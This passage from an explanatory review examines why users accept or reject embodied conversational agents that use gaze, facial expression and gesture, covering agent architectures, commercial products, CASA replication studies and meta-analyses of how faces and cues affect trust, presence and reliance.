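# Why users accept or reject conversational agents that use gaze, facial expression and gesture

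## Embodied conversational agents and the cues they give

An embodied conversational agent is a computer system that converses through a visible face or body, on a screen, in virtual reality or as a robot. As it speaks and processes speech, it looks at the user, nods, smiles or moves its hands. Researchers built early versions in the 1990s as tutors and presenters, and companies now sell agents with photorealistic faces that answer video calls. People react to a machine's glance or nod in some of the ways they react to a person's. The Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) thesis holds that they do so automatically, even though they know it is a machine. Yet many users dislike these agents or stop using them.

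In *Nudge Nudge Wink Wink* (2000), Justine Cassell described the new systems as interfaces that "have bodies and know how to use them for conversation". Knowing how to use the body matters as much as having one. A portrait beside a chat window does not make a text chatbot embodied, because the face has no behaviour. A voice assistant has tone and timing but no visible face or body.

An avatar, in the strict sense, is a figure that stands in for a real person. Kullmann, Menzel and Latoschik (2023), in *An Evaluation of Other Avatar Facial Animation Methods for Social VR*, built one for an actor, recorded his half-minute answers to conversation prompts, and showed the figure to 44 people with a static face, with expressions tracked from his own face, or with expressions that software synthesized. A tracked smile is the actor's smile, passed along. When an agent smiles, there is no smiling person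 behind it. (Companies blur the word: Meta calls the face of its AI agent an avatar.)

In *Embodied Conversational Agents*, Cassell argued in 2001 that people need to locate the intelligence they are dealing with, and that a body is the most familiar place to find it. Her example is a pedestrian stuck in front of an automatic door who cannot find the sensor and so cannot work out which movement would open it. A body also lets users rely on what they know about other people instead of inventing a theory of the machine. She limited the case to tasks where social collaboration is central, and warned that the pitch of a voice or the tilt of a head can evoke stereotypes of gender, race and age that no designer planned. The interface researcher Ben Shneiderman, whom she quotes, rejected the idea, arguing that cars do not run on legs and planes do not flap their wings, so a mature interface has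 no reason to look like a person. His analogy is a good one for getting work done, but it is weaker against Cassell's point, which concerns how users make sense of what they are dealing with.

### Cues and the signals people read from them

A social cue is a perceptible feature from which people draw conclusions, called signals, about another's mind or intentions. For example, when someone looks at you (the cue), you take them to be interested (the signal).

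Behaviors do not map one-to-one onto functions. Cassell put this as a design principle: "Behaviors are not functions." A nod can show that the listener is following, greet someone, or stress a word. A listener can also show that they are following by murmuring "mhm" instead of nodding. Gaze is just as ambiguous. A speaker looks at the listener to check for understanding, looks up while searching for a word, looks down when sad, and may stare to show that they will not back down.

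Cassell analyzed a short recording of a young woman describing a house to a young man. She looks up and away as she plans her sentence. She says that a porch surrounds the house, while her hands show that it covers only three sides. She then looks at him in silence and continues only after he nods. She uses her hands to add information that her words leave out, and her gaze to manage the conversation rather than to describe the house.

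Behaviour that manages the conversation in this way without expressing emotion is called envelope feedback. The man's nod is also a backchannel, a short listener signal that does not take the turn. It is contingent behaviour as well, because what she had just done triggered it. A figure that nodded every eight seconds would give the same cue without the contingency, and might still seem to the user to be following the conversation. This impression is called perceived attention, and it can exist whether or not the system has processed anything the user said.

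Listeners use gestures to understand what a speaker means, but afterwards they cannot recall which gestures they saw. Asking users which cues influenced them is therefore risky. Comparing people who met an agent with a given cue to people who met the same agent without it provides better evidence.

### How an agent produces a nod

Suppose a user says "I might leave my job, because", then stops and looks at the floor. Speech recognition turns the sound from a microphone into text, while a perception model uses the camera image to estimate the user's expression and direction of gaze. Another component estimates whether the user has finished speaking. A language model writes a reply. Software then plans the accompanying behaviour (keep the eyes on the user, nod slightly, do not smile), and a renderer draws the face, matching the lips to the sounds and raising an eyebrow on the stressed word.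 Tavus, a San Francisco company that sells video agents, divides the work in roughly this way. Its Raven model handles perception, Sparrow handles turn-taking and Phoenix draws the agent.

Conversational agents often get the timing of their replies wrong. Most voice systems wait for silence before replying, as Tavus explained when it released its Sparrow-1 model in January 2026, which causes both delays and interruptions. A user who goes silent and looks at the floor, for example, may not have finished. *VideoFDB*, a benchmark by Mazumdar, Park and colleagues from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses a similar case in which a speaker pauses for a second and a half in the middle of a question. A system with only audio may take the pause as a cue to reply. Video gives it another clue, since people often look away while they think.

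Agents in the 1990s and 2000s followed rules to choose their behaviour. Designers listed the functions a conversation needs and assigned suitable behaviours to each. To give up the turn, the agent looked at the user and brought its hands to its lap. To give feedback, it nodded, or said "mhm" if its head was already in use. Some designers added models of emotion and personality, or matched the facial expression to the purpose of the sentence, such as wide eyes for imploring. The system then typically played a prerecorded animation. These agents run easily in real time, but Mughal, Dabral and colleagues (2026), in *MIBURI*, describe their movement as rigid and lacking variety, with separate phases for speaking and listening that real conversation does not have.

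Newer systems learn movement from recordings of people. Many of the most expressive gesture generators animate each moment using the speech that comes after it as well as the speech before it. This works for a film but not for live talk, where the rest of the sentence does not exist yet. Speed alone does not solve this problem. Mughal and colleagues treat being causal, which means using only past input, as a separate requirement from being fast enough.

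Their own system, MIBURI, takes its input from inside Moshi, an open-source speech model that processes the user's voice while producing its own. Moshi works in steps of 0.08 seconds. At each step, MIBURI reads Moshi's internal codes for words and sound, before they become audible speech, and produces two frames of motion. It describes the motion with 20 codes, eight each for the upper and lower body and four for the face. One network predicts the first code from the motion and speech so far, and another fills in the remaining codes level by level. Networks of this type otherwise drift towards an average pose, so the researchers added a training objective that rewards movement matching the particular recording. A second objective trains the network to distinguish speaking from listening, which prevents spurious gestures while the user talks.

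When an agent follows rules, a programmer can point to the reason for a nod, and an experimenter can remove the nods while keeping everything else. Newer agents learn to nod from regularities in recordings, so no line of code gives the reason.

Many current agents are hybrids called cascades, in which a language model writes the reply, a speech model voices it, and the resulting sound drives a generated face. Mazumdar and colleagues tested cascades as part of a benchmark built on 237 clips from real video calls, with a language model as judge. The cascades were good at yielding the turn, but they could not insert cues while the user was speaking, when a listener would normally nod. They also ran 2.8 to 3.5 seconds behind people, late enough for a nod to fall on a different sentence. The alternative is a full-duplex system, which receives and produces sound and video at the same time.

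### Agents in use in late 2026

The most widely marketed example is probably Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which carries out tasks for its user. It launched in September 2026 as a text chat in which users could name the agent and create its avatar (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). In November Meta began adding a voice and a moving face, starting in the United States. Users can use voice alone, put the figure beside the chat or talk to it full screen. The default is a cartoon character nicknamed Jolly, which users can swap for a person or an animal, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”*, 2026). One model generates the words and their delivery together, and a second turns the same data stream into expression, lip movement and gesture at 25 frames a second. The first response arrives about 870 milliseconds after the user stops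 talking.

The figure also moves while the user is still speaking, "so you can tell it's following along", according to Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice*. But the user can tell only that the face is reacting, because software could time a nod to the rhythm of a voice without processing what is said. The reply is a better test of whether the agent is following.

Other companies sell the technology to businesses. Tavus lists a service for mock job interviews with more than 100,000 users, daily check-ins with older people living at home, and a sales agent called Piper. Piper's maker reports twice as many conversations and six times as many meetings booked with qualified buyers, but those sales figures describe the whole product and don't show how much the face contributed. The technology also needs less hardware than it used to. Lemon Slice (2025) generates a full-body figure at 20 frames a second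 on a single graphics processor.

On 1 October 2026 Tavus announced Griffin, a full-duplex model that replaces the cascade with a single video-to-video system. Tavus's *Griffin* reports a live study in which people had a one-minute video call with the model without knowing what it was, and 48% afterwards believed they had talked with a real person. Earlier systems, including Tavus's own cascade, had reached at most 2%. Only selected testers can use Griffin for now, in a lighter version.

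Tavus calls this passing the video Turing test, but Griffin's 48% is the share of callers who believed the one partner they met was a real person. It should be compared with the share who would believe a real person was real after a minute on video, which is presumably far above half. A 50% benchmark applies when judges compare a person and a machine directly. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then pick the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5, which the researchers had prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if nobody could tell the machine from a human. Cassell had imagined a similar face-to-face test in 2000, with judges comparing a real video link and an agent.

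The jump from 2% is still very large. If callers were equally unsuspecting of the older systems, a general readiness to assume they were talking to a human cannot explain it. But the study measured whether callers mistook the system for a human. It did not establish whether that mistake amounts to deception, or whether callers would take Griffin's advice or call again.

### Presence, trust, reliance and acceptance

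Researchers use four terms for what a user may feel or do. Social presence is the sense of being with another social being. Subjective trust is how reliable, capable or well-meaning users say an agent is. Reliance, which some call behavioural trust, means acting on the agent's advice or taking a risk based on what it says. Acceptance means being willing to use the agent and, in a stronger sense, continuing to use it when there are alternatives.

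A user can feel strong social presence and report trust in an agent without relying on it or continuing to use it. Imagine a woman who rehearses for a job interview with a video agent. She feels that somebody is there, so social presence is high, and on a questionnaire she rates the agent competent and well-meaning. But when it suggests a salary to ask for, she looks the figure up elsewhere and asks for what she finds. She reports trusting the agent but has not relied on its advice. A week later she cancels the subscription and practises with her sister. Her neighbour, meanwhile, uses a text-only timetable bot. He has no sense of anyone being there and has never thought about whether he trusts it, but he relies on it every morning to tell him which train to catch.

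Studies of these outcomes usually report an effect size, which expresses how large a difference or association is. For two groups the common measure is *d*, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

If people rate a nodding agent 4.75 for trust on a seven-point scale and a motionless one 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.5. If scores are normally distributed, about 69% of the first group would then rate their agent above the second group's average, compared with 50% if nodding made no difference. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hedges' *g* corrects *d* for a bias in small samples and is interpreted the same way. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. By convention, an *r* of 0.1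 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. With groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.24. A correlation between two answers on the same questionnaire, such as ratings of presence and trust, doesn't show which influenced the other, or whether users rated both highly simply because they liked the agent.

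## Do people respond to machines as they do to people?

Much of the case for giving a machine a face rests on experiments that Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University began in the early 1990s. They took established findings about how people treat each other and repeated the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) reviews the results. People preferred computers that flattered them, and rated a computer more favourably if the experimenters had assigned them to its team. They judged a computer with a female voice to be more expert on love and relationships, and one with a male voice to know more about computers.

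CASA goes further than these findings. According to CASA, people learn rules for dealing with one another, and social cues such as language or a voice trigger those rules, even in people who know that they are using a machine and would deny that it deserves courtesy. The theory applies this to everyone, experienced programmers as much as beginners. Reeves and Nass wrote, "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media."

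The Stanford group explained the effect in two ways. The first is evolutionary: for most of human history only living things behaved socially, so the brain did not evolve a way to tell a social machine from a person, and a few decades are too short for that to change. The second is that people follow scripts, which are remembered sequences of behaviour for familiar situations, such as ordering a beer. When a computer asks a question, it activates the script for answering a person, and the user follows it without considering whether it fits. The difference matters for any test of the theory, because an evolved reaction should look the same in 1994 and 2022, whereas a learned one can change as people get used to machines.

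Nass and his colleagues also limited their claim to objects that give "enough cues" to seem worthy of a social response and that seem to be the source of what they communicate, unlike a telephone, which only carries someone else's words. Gambino and colleagues point out that nobody has defined "enough". Their example of too little is a stapler with googly eyes glued to it. Without a definition, a defender of CASA can explain away any failed experiment by saying that the machine had too few cues. The fairest test therefore uses a setup in which the Stanford group found the effect.

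### The politeness experiment

If a teacher asks what you thought of her lesson, you will probably give a kinder answer than if someone else asks. In 1994 Nass and his colleagues reported that people extend this courtesy to a computer. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. It has four steps:

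1. **Tutoring.** The computer presents 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and the participant marks how much they already knew about each. The instructions say that the computer picks the facts from a pool of 1,000 to suit the participant. In reality everyone gets the same 20.
2. **Test.** The participant answers 12 multiple-choice questions, such as what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. None of them has an objectively correct answer.
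3. **Scoring.** The computer tells every participant that they got 8 of the 12 right. It also praises its own teaching, in sentences such as "this computer performed extremely well".
4. **Evaluation.** The participant rates the tutoring and the scoring on 21 items, using adjectives such as helpful, fair and warm. Some do this on the computer that taught them, and others on an identical computer in the next room.

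The two groups differed only in where they filled in the questionnaire, so higher ratings from those who answered on the tutoring computer suggest that they were being polite to it. The researchers kept other cues to a minimum by giving the computer no face or voice and having it call itself "this computer" rather than "I".

In the original experiment, the average positivity index was 5.6 when people gave their ratings on the same computer and 4.5 when they used the other one, with ten people in each group. The difference gives a *d* of about 1.6, twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less from person to person, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Heyselaar tested 132 students and found an average of 5.7 in both groups (*d* = −0.03), with about the same variation in each.

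How much does this rule out? Heyselaar had 74 people in one group and 58 in the other, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly

$$-0.03 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{74}+\tfrac{1}{58}} \;\approx\; -0.37 \text{ to } 0.31$$

The original experiment was small, so its interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 2.6, but all of it lies above Heyselaar's. Her result therefore rules out the original large effect, at least for Dutch students using a plain desktop computer in 2022, but not a small one. She would have needed about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2.

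The size of the original effect is also doubtful because the experiment was small. With ten people per group, a difference reaches statistical significance only if *d* is above about 0.94, which is very large. If the true effect is small, a significant result will therefore exaggerate it. People may have become less polite to computers since 1994, but they may also never have been as polite as the experiment suggested.

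### Has the effect worn off?

Heyselaar thinks people respond socially to machines when the technology is new to them. The Stanford students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, and they had no internet at home, so a computer that taught them, graded them and praised its own performance was strange to them. She argues that later studies found social responses to new technology, such as a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to familiar technology, such as a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021. If she is right, the agents now on sale will lose their social effect within a generation.

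The evidence for this is thin. Her experiment compared two dates, so it cannot separate novelty from other changes between them. Her sorting of the earlier studies is also debatable, since few people in 2003 had much experience of chatbots, and few in 2021 regularly talked to robots. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists another failed attempt, a conceptual replication by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020). They looked for the same kind of polite answer in people's dealings with a robot, and their data did not support the hypothesis. If novelty made people polite, the effect should have been likely to appear with a robot.

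Some evidence also counts against the novelty explanation. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, cite a 2004 experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which people with more computer experience responded more warmly to a computer's flattery, whereas the novelty explanation would predict less warmth. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* reports a 2026 near-replication, done when chatbots were no longer novel, of a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, humanlike style. The style still increased social presence, and through it improved people's attitude to the brand, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original. It had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

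Heyselaar raises a different objection to her own result. People now assume that computers share data, so a participant who moves to the next room may think that the second computer will pass the ratings back to the first, or that both are the same system, and may be polite on both. The scores fit this explanation well. Both of her groups averaged 5.7, close to the 5.6 of the original study's polite group and well above the 4.5 of its frank group. But the two studies tested different students in different countries three decades apart, and Heyselaar's students may have liked the tutor more.

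The original experiment had a third group, which answered on paper. Heyselaar left it out because people may rate things differently on paper and on screen for reasons unrelated to politeness. But a questionnaire that no computer will read is needed to test the shared-data objection. In a version with an embodied virtual agent called MAX, people rated the agent more highly when it asked for their opinion itself than when they answered a paper questionnaire. That result favours CASA, although the switch to paper could explain some of the difference.

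The claim that everyone responds to machines as they do to people, whatever their experience, is unsupported but has not been refuted. Lombard and Xu report a 2010 study by Lee in which analytical people responded less to a computer's flattery than intuitive people did. This difference is hard to explain if the response is involuntary.

### What changes when people think the partner is human

The politeness experiment had no human tutor, so it can show that people follow a social rule with a computer, but not that they follow it as strongly as they would with a person. A better way to test that is to keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only whether participants believe they are dealing with a person or a computer.

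A rival theory, the threshold model of social influence, gives a central role to users' beliefs about whether a person or a computer controls the figure. Jim Blascovich and his colleagues proposed in 2002 that a figure under human control always has social influence, because users know that a person is behind it, while a figure under computer control has influence only if its behaviour is realistic enough to cross a threshold. Belief matters little for automatic reactions, such as flinching when a virtual character fires a gun, but much more for deliberate ones, such as deciding how seriously to take the character's praise.

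Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), asked 130 students to imagine that their plane had crashed in the desert. The students ranked twelve salvaged items by their importance for survival and then discussed the ranking with a partner by text. The researchers told some that the partner was a computer program and others that it was a student in the next room, but all received replies from the same script. Those who believed their partner was human wrote longer comments (35 words on average, compared with 28). They also made 11.9 statements that dealt with the relationship, such as compliments, advice, personal remarks and sarcasm, compared with 2.8 for those who believed their partner was a computer.

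The difference was clear enough that two coders correctly guessed a student's group from the transcript 79% of the time. Students with an assertive personality made nearly three hostile remarks on average when a bossy partner was supposedly human, but took the same bossy lines calmly from a supposed program. Believing that the partner was a machine made students care much less about managing a relationship with it, even though they rated both partners as equally expert.

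Questionnaires can miss differences in how people respond to humans and machines. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007), 40 students did a mock job interview with a recorded voice, filtered so that it could pass for a person or a machine. Students smiled more when they thought the interviewer was human, and they filled silences more often (0.47 against 0.28 on a scale from never to always). Their ratings of the interviewer did not clearly differ, but with so few participants the study could easily have missed a difference. The interviewer's decision affected students in much the same way whether they thought it was a human or a machine. Those accepted for the job were more excited afterwards than those rejected, and found the interviewer more likeable.

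The smiles are hard to fit into the threshold model's division between automatic and deliberate reactions. People can smile on purpose to make a good impression, which is how Aharoni and Fridlund interpret these smiles, but nobody plans every smile in an interview. People's beliefs about their partner seem to affect even behaviour they barely think about.

### Belief against behaviour

In *Does Humanity Matter?*, Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues (2012) compared the effects of what people believe about an agent and the cues it gives. They asked 90 adults in the Los Angeles area personal questions, such as what had been the biggest disappointment in their life. Half read the questions as text, and the other half heard them from a female virtual figure that nodded and shifted its posture in response to their voice and movements. Within each half, some believed they were dealing with another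 participant and others with an artificial intelligence program. An experimenter in the next room actually triggered all the questions.

Appel and colleagues took 20 measures, from questionnaire scores to the number of words spoken. Whether people believed their partner was a human or a computer changed only one, social presence, which averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale for those who believed it was human and 3.2 for the others. Even this difference may partly reflect the wording of the scale, which includes an item about whether "the person" appears to be conscious and alive. The virtual figure changed three measures. People who saw it had a stronger sense of mutual awareness, reported paying more attention and described the partner less negatively. The researchers concluded that cues matter more than belief, as Nass had argued.

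The score of three to one is less decisive than it looks. With 20 measures, one will cross the usual 5% threshold by chance on average. Dividing the threshold by 20 to correct for this leaves one effect on each side, social presence for belief and mutual awareness for the figure. The sample was also too small to dismiss belief, because an experiment with 45 people on each side of the comparison misses a medium-sized effect about a third of the time. The figure spoke its questions once, while the text stayed on the screen, so people may have paid attention to the figure simply to avoid missing the question.

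Neither belief nor the figure affected how much people said or how intimate their answers were. This is evidence against the threshold model, since telling a stranger about your greatest disappointment is personal and at least partly deliberate. The results may differ from Shechtman and Horowitz's because the tasks were different. Shechtman and Horowitz's students had to argue with a partner who disagreed, so they had a relationship to manage. Appel's participants answered three questions from a listener who never argued back.

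Language models allow a sharper test because their replies can now pass for a person's. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany exchanged answers to a series of questions with a partner they had never met, a procedure known to make strangers feel close quickly. The partner's answers came either from real students or from PaLM 2, a Google language model playing fictional students. The researchers had collected all these answers in advance, so no partner reacted to what a participant wrote.

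Participants rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost completely overlapping. When the topics were personal and every partner was labelled human, participants felt closer to the language model than to the real students (4.5 against 3.9). The model's answers revealed more about its fictional self than the students' answers did about them, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. When the partner was labelled an AI, participants felt less close (*d* of about 0.25) and wrote shorter answers. But closeness still grew during the exchange, by 1.0 points on the nine-point scale with the AI label and 1.2 with the human label.

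Students who believed they were exchanging confidences with a machine still came to feel closer to it, which is good evidence for a modest version of CASA, the claim that people treat computers as social actors. But labelling the partner a machine was enough to reduce how close students felt and how much they wrote, which is evidence that people don't respond to machines and people in the same way.

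Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, concluded that people respond to the computer itself rather than to the programmer behind it. They gave everyone the same interaction, but told some people that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which they should not have done if people think of the programmer anyway. Responses also differed in a second version that replaced the programmer with an imagined person elsewhere on the network.

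The argument against the programmer theory also weakens CASA's claim that people treat computers just as they treat each other. The argument works only because people respond differently to the same interaction when they believe that a person is behind it.

### Comparing agents and people across many studies

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 146 studies that compared people's responses to an agent with their responses to a person in the same role. The agent and the person performed the task equally well and differed only in identity and, in some studies, voice or appearance. Negative values in the table mean a weaker response to the agent.

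| Response | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed agency (capacity to act intentionally) | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Attributed responsibility | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
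| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Subjective trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Reliance | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Social alignment | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

People rely on agents about as much as on other people. They also align with agents to a similar degree, including by taking their advice, matching their movements and keeping a comfortable distance. But they share less with agents, feel less guilt towards them and see them as less able to act on purpose.

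The equal reliance does not support CASA, because if an agent's advice is as good as a person's, relying on it equally is sensible without any social rule. A better test is the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to the other. A computer cannot enjoy the money, so a user who gave it as much as they would give a person would be following a social rule where it has no purpose. On average, people give the machine less. The matching of movements is more promising evidence for CASA, since there is no obvious practical reason to fall into rhythm with a machine.

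This pattern fits the threshold model better than the original CASA thesis. The differences are clearest when people decide what they owe a partner or what kind of thing it is, and are smaller or absent when people coordinate with it. Even so, the averages for generosity do not show that people treat agents as mere objects. In experiments cited by Zhou and colleagues, players compensated an agent that others had left out of a ball-tossing game, though less than they would have compensated a person.

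Several of the averages combine studies with very different results. Agents were less likeable than people when the two looked different (*g* = −0.54), but hardly less likeable when they looked alike (−0.06). People attributed far less agency to agents than to humans when they met them face to face (−1.25), but the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant when they interacted through a computer (−0.37). Some of the differences in how people respond to machines may therefore come from how the machines look or the setting in which people meet them.

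Results also depend on whether people interact with an agent or only imagine it from a written description. People rated agents well below humans on qualities such as rapport and empathy when they imagined the interaction (−0.71), but the difference disappeared when they interacted in real time (0.08). Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Vignettes or Bots*, compared the two methods directly and found early evidence that results from described chatbots may not carry over to real ones. People may have a low opinion of conversational agents in general and still get on reasonably well with one they use.

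Zhou and colleagues found no robust effect of participants' age, gender or region, which somewhat supports the claim that social responses are widespread. But they did not test the effect of experience with technology. Their search ended in February 2024 and included no studies of generative AI, so the table describes how people responded to older and mostly less capable systems, usually in a single session.

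### Automatic responses and deliberate ones

According to CASA, people not only treat computers socially but do so without thinking. The alternative explanation is anthropomorphism, in which people consciously attribute human characteristics to a thing, as when a driver names a cherished car. Nass and his colleagues rejected this explanation because their participants denied that computers deserved social treatment. But people may deny a belief because it sounds foolish, so these denials are weak evidence that the responses were automatic. Gambino and colleagues note that studies which failed to find CASA effects did not establish whether participants were interacting mindlessly. Some participants may have noticed that the partner was a machine and deliberately treated it as one.

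The two explanations make different predictions. Reeves and Nass held that anthropomorphism takes effort and tends to lapse when people are tired or distracted, but that automatic responses do neither. If they are right, a distracted user should still be polite to an agent but stop attributing feelings to it. Asking people whether they think computers have feelings cannot show which explanation is right.

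Lombard and Xu try to keep both explanations by proposing that a machine's cues determine which process is at work. They argue that any one primary cue is enough to make people perceive a machine as a social being. The primary cues are a face, gaze, gesture, a human-sounding voice, and a human or animal shape. Secondary cues, such as size, movement, written language and a machine-sounding voice, are not enough on their own. They expect machines with many strong cues to set off automatic responses, and machines with few to seem social only to people who deliberately imagine them that way.

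On this account, the failure of the politeness experiment is not very surprising. A desktop computer that communicates in text has only secondary cues, while an embodied conversational agent has nearly all the primary ones. A result from a bare desktop would therefore be weak evidence about an agent with a moving face. The account's weak point is its claim that a single primary cue is sufficient to produce a social response. In Lee's 2010 study, cartoon characters made a computer seem more attractive and trustworthy but did not make its flattery more effective, so a face can affect one social response without affecting another. Lombard and Xu also count unease at an almost-human figure as a sign that people perceive it as social, and they suggest that even a hammer has a subtle social element. The theory becomes hard to test if nearly any reaction to nearly any object supports it.

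Gambino and colleagues may have the best explanation for the mixed results. They agree that people often respond to machines without thinking, but doubt that these responses always follow the rules people use with each other. After years with phones and voice assistants, users may have learned separate scripts for machines. For example, someone who would never interrupt a dinner guest may interrupt a voice assistant without thinking, because they are following a rule they learned for machines.

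This idea can account for the failed politeness replication without assuming that social responses fade as the novelty wears off. It also explains why people might coordinate with agents as they do with each other but be less generous to them. So far, though, it is mainly an explanation after the fact. To test it, researchers would need to check whether people with more experience of a particular kind of agent share specific habits towards it, and whether they keep to them even when distracted.

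### What survives of CASA

Social cues can change how people feel and act towards something they know to be a machine, and this is the part of CASA that holds up best. Kleinert's students grew closer to a partner they believed was an AI, and a chatbot's conversational style still increased social presence in 2026. But people do not treat machines as they treat each other. They put more into the relationship when they believe the same words come from a human, and they are more generous to people than to machines.

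It is still unclear whether everyone automatically responds to machines as they do to people, and the classic experiments cannot settle the question for today's agents. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that those experiments typically gave people a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. Current agents adapt to their users and remember them, which gives people more to respond to but also far more opportunity to learn how a machine differs from a person.

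## How much a face adds, and how much its behaviour adds

An experiment that compares plain text with an animated, talking face adds appearance and behaviour at once, and usually a voice as well, so the results can't show which of them made the difference. This matters to a company that wants users to trust its text chatbot for tax forms more, and is choosing between putting a portrait beside the chat and paying for a face that looks at the user, nods and smiles.

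### Text against a talking face

In 1996, Lee Sproull and her colleagues had a computer give people a career-counselling interview, either in text or through a computer-generated face with a moving mouth. One version of the face was stern and another more pleasant. People who answered a face attributed some personality traits to it, were more aroused and presented themselves more positively than people who answered text, who embellished little.

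People try to make a good impression on a human interviewer, so doing the same with an agent is a social response. It may not be a benefit, because a careers adviser needs honest answers. In an earlier experiment by Walker, Sproull and Subramani, people who answered a questionnaire given by a talking face spent longer on it, made fewer mistakes and wrote more comments than people who saw only text. But they liked the more expressive of the two faces less.

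Foster's survey, *Enhancing Human-Computer Interaction with Embodied Conversational Agents* (2007), describes an experiment by Prendinger and colleagues that separated the face from the voice. They used the same synthetic voice to describe pictures of a Tokyo apartment on a website, and added an agent that pointed left or right, written text, or nothing. People followed the agent's directions and looked mostly at its face, yet they rated the voice on its own as the most useful for the task. In another experiment in the survey, people remembered less of a message about healthy eating when an animated head called Greta presented it than when they read it or only heard it. The loss was smaller when Greta's expressions fitted her words. A face may draw some of people's attention away from the content.

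The best-known estimate of how much a face adds comes from *A meta-analysis of the impact of … human-like faces on user experiences in interfaces* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007). It pooled 25 studies and found that adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variance in the results. Percentages of variance make effects look smaller than they are. The square root of 0.025 gives a correlation of about 0.16, or a *d* of about 0.32, which is between small and medium.

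The effects were significantly larger on people's answers in questionnaires and interviews than on behavioural measures such as task performance and memory. The 2.5% therefore probably understates a face's effect on ratings and overstates its effect on performance. Yee and colleagues also found that adding an agent had more effect than animating it more realistically, which would suggest that the tax company should pay for the portrait but not for the nodding.

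### Whose face it is

An average over many faces cannot show whether the choice of face matters. *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a mock job interview. The 215 participants, black and white men and women in Britain, Germany and the United States, each spoke for about three minutes with a photorealistic agent controlled by a language model. The agent was black or white and male or female, but its software and voice settings were always the same. Afterwards the agent told every participant that they had not got the job.

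Participants trusted the interviewer about equally whether or not it shared their race or gender, with average ratings of about 5.5 on a seven-point scale. With about 107 people on each side of the comparison, the study could have missed a small effect but probably not a medium one. After the rejection, however, participants whose interviewer was of the other race agreed more that their ethnicity had affected how it treated them (2.19 against 1.82 on a five-point scale), although both averages were on the "disagree" side.

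Participants rated trust before they heard the decision, and bias and fairness after it. The results therefore show only that the interviewer's identity did not affect trust while the interview was going well. It might still affect trust after the decision. A company that tested its agent only on satisfied users would miss the problem.

People who shared only race or only gender with the interviewer rated the fairness of the outcome lower (about 2.63) than people who shared both (2.92) or neither (2.90). Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed cues invite closer scrutiny. The result needs to be replicated before anyone designs around it, because theories of group loyalty would predict that ratings rise steadily from no match to full match, and the *p*-value is 0.030 in a study that tested many outcomes.

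Participants also rated the black interviewers higher than the white ones on competence-related trust (5.64 against 5.28, *d* about 0.35). But the study used only two black faces and two white ones, so the difference could come from those particular faces. This is less of a problem for the results on matching, because every face matched some participants and not others.

*研究：人类更喜好拟人形象AI智能体，但也存在“性别”偏见* (IT之家, 2026) reports a University of Limerick experiment that compared a human face with other ways of presenting an AI agent. In a virtual office, 189 knowledge workers collaborated with three AI colleagues that ran on the same underlying model. One appeared as a chat window, one as a small robot and one as a human figure, either a man called Johan or a woman called Johanna. The workers then rated the agents and divided further development resources among them as a kind of pay.

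The human figure received more trust and more pay than the others. The robot earned no more trust than the chat window, which suggests that a body alone is not enough to increase trust. Johanna and Johan earned similar trust, but Johanna received significantly less pay, even though most of the workers interviewed did not think the agent's gender had influenced them. Yee and colleagues found that ratings usually respond more than behaviour does, but here the gender bias appeared only in pay.

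### Appearance, movement and facial cues in the averages

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) provides the most detailed comparison of individual cues. It tests whether some cues are more powerful than others, as Lombard and Xu's division into primary and secondary cues implies. Its two meta-analyses, one on trust and one on social presence, cover 39 articles published up to May 2020. Each effect comes from comparing a more human-like version of an agent with a less human-like one.

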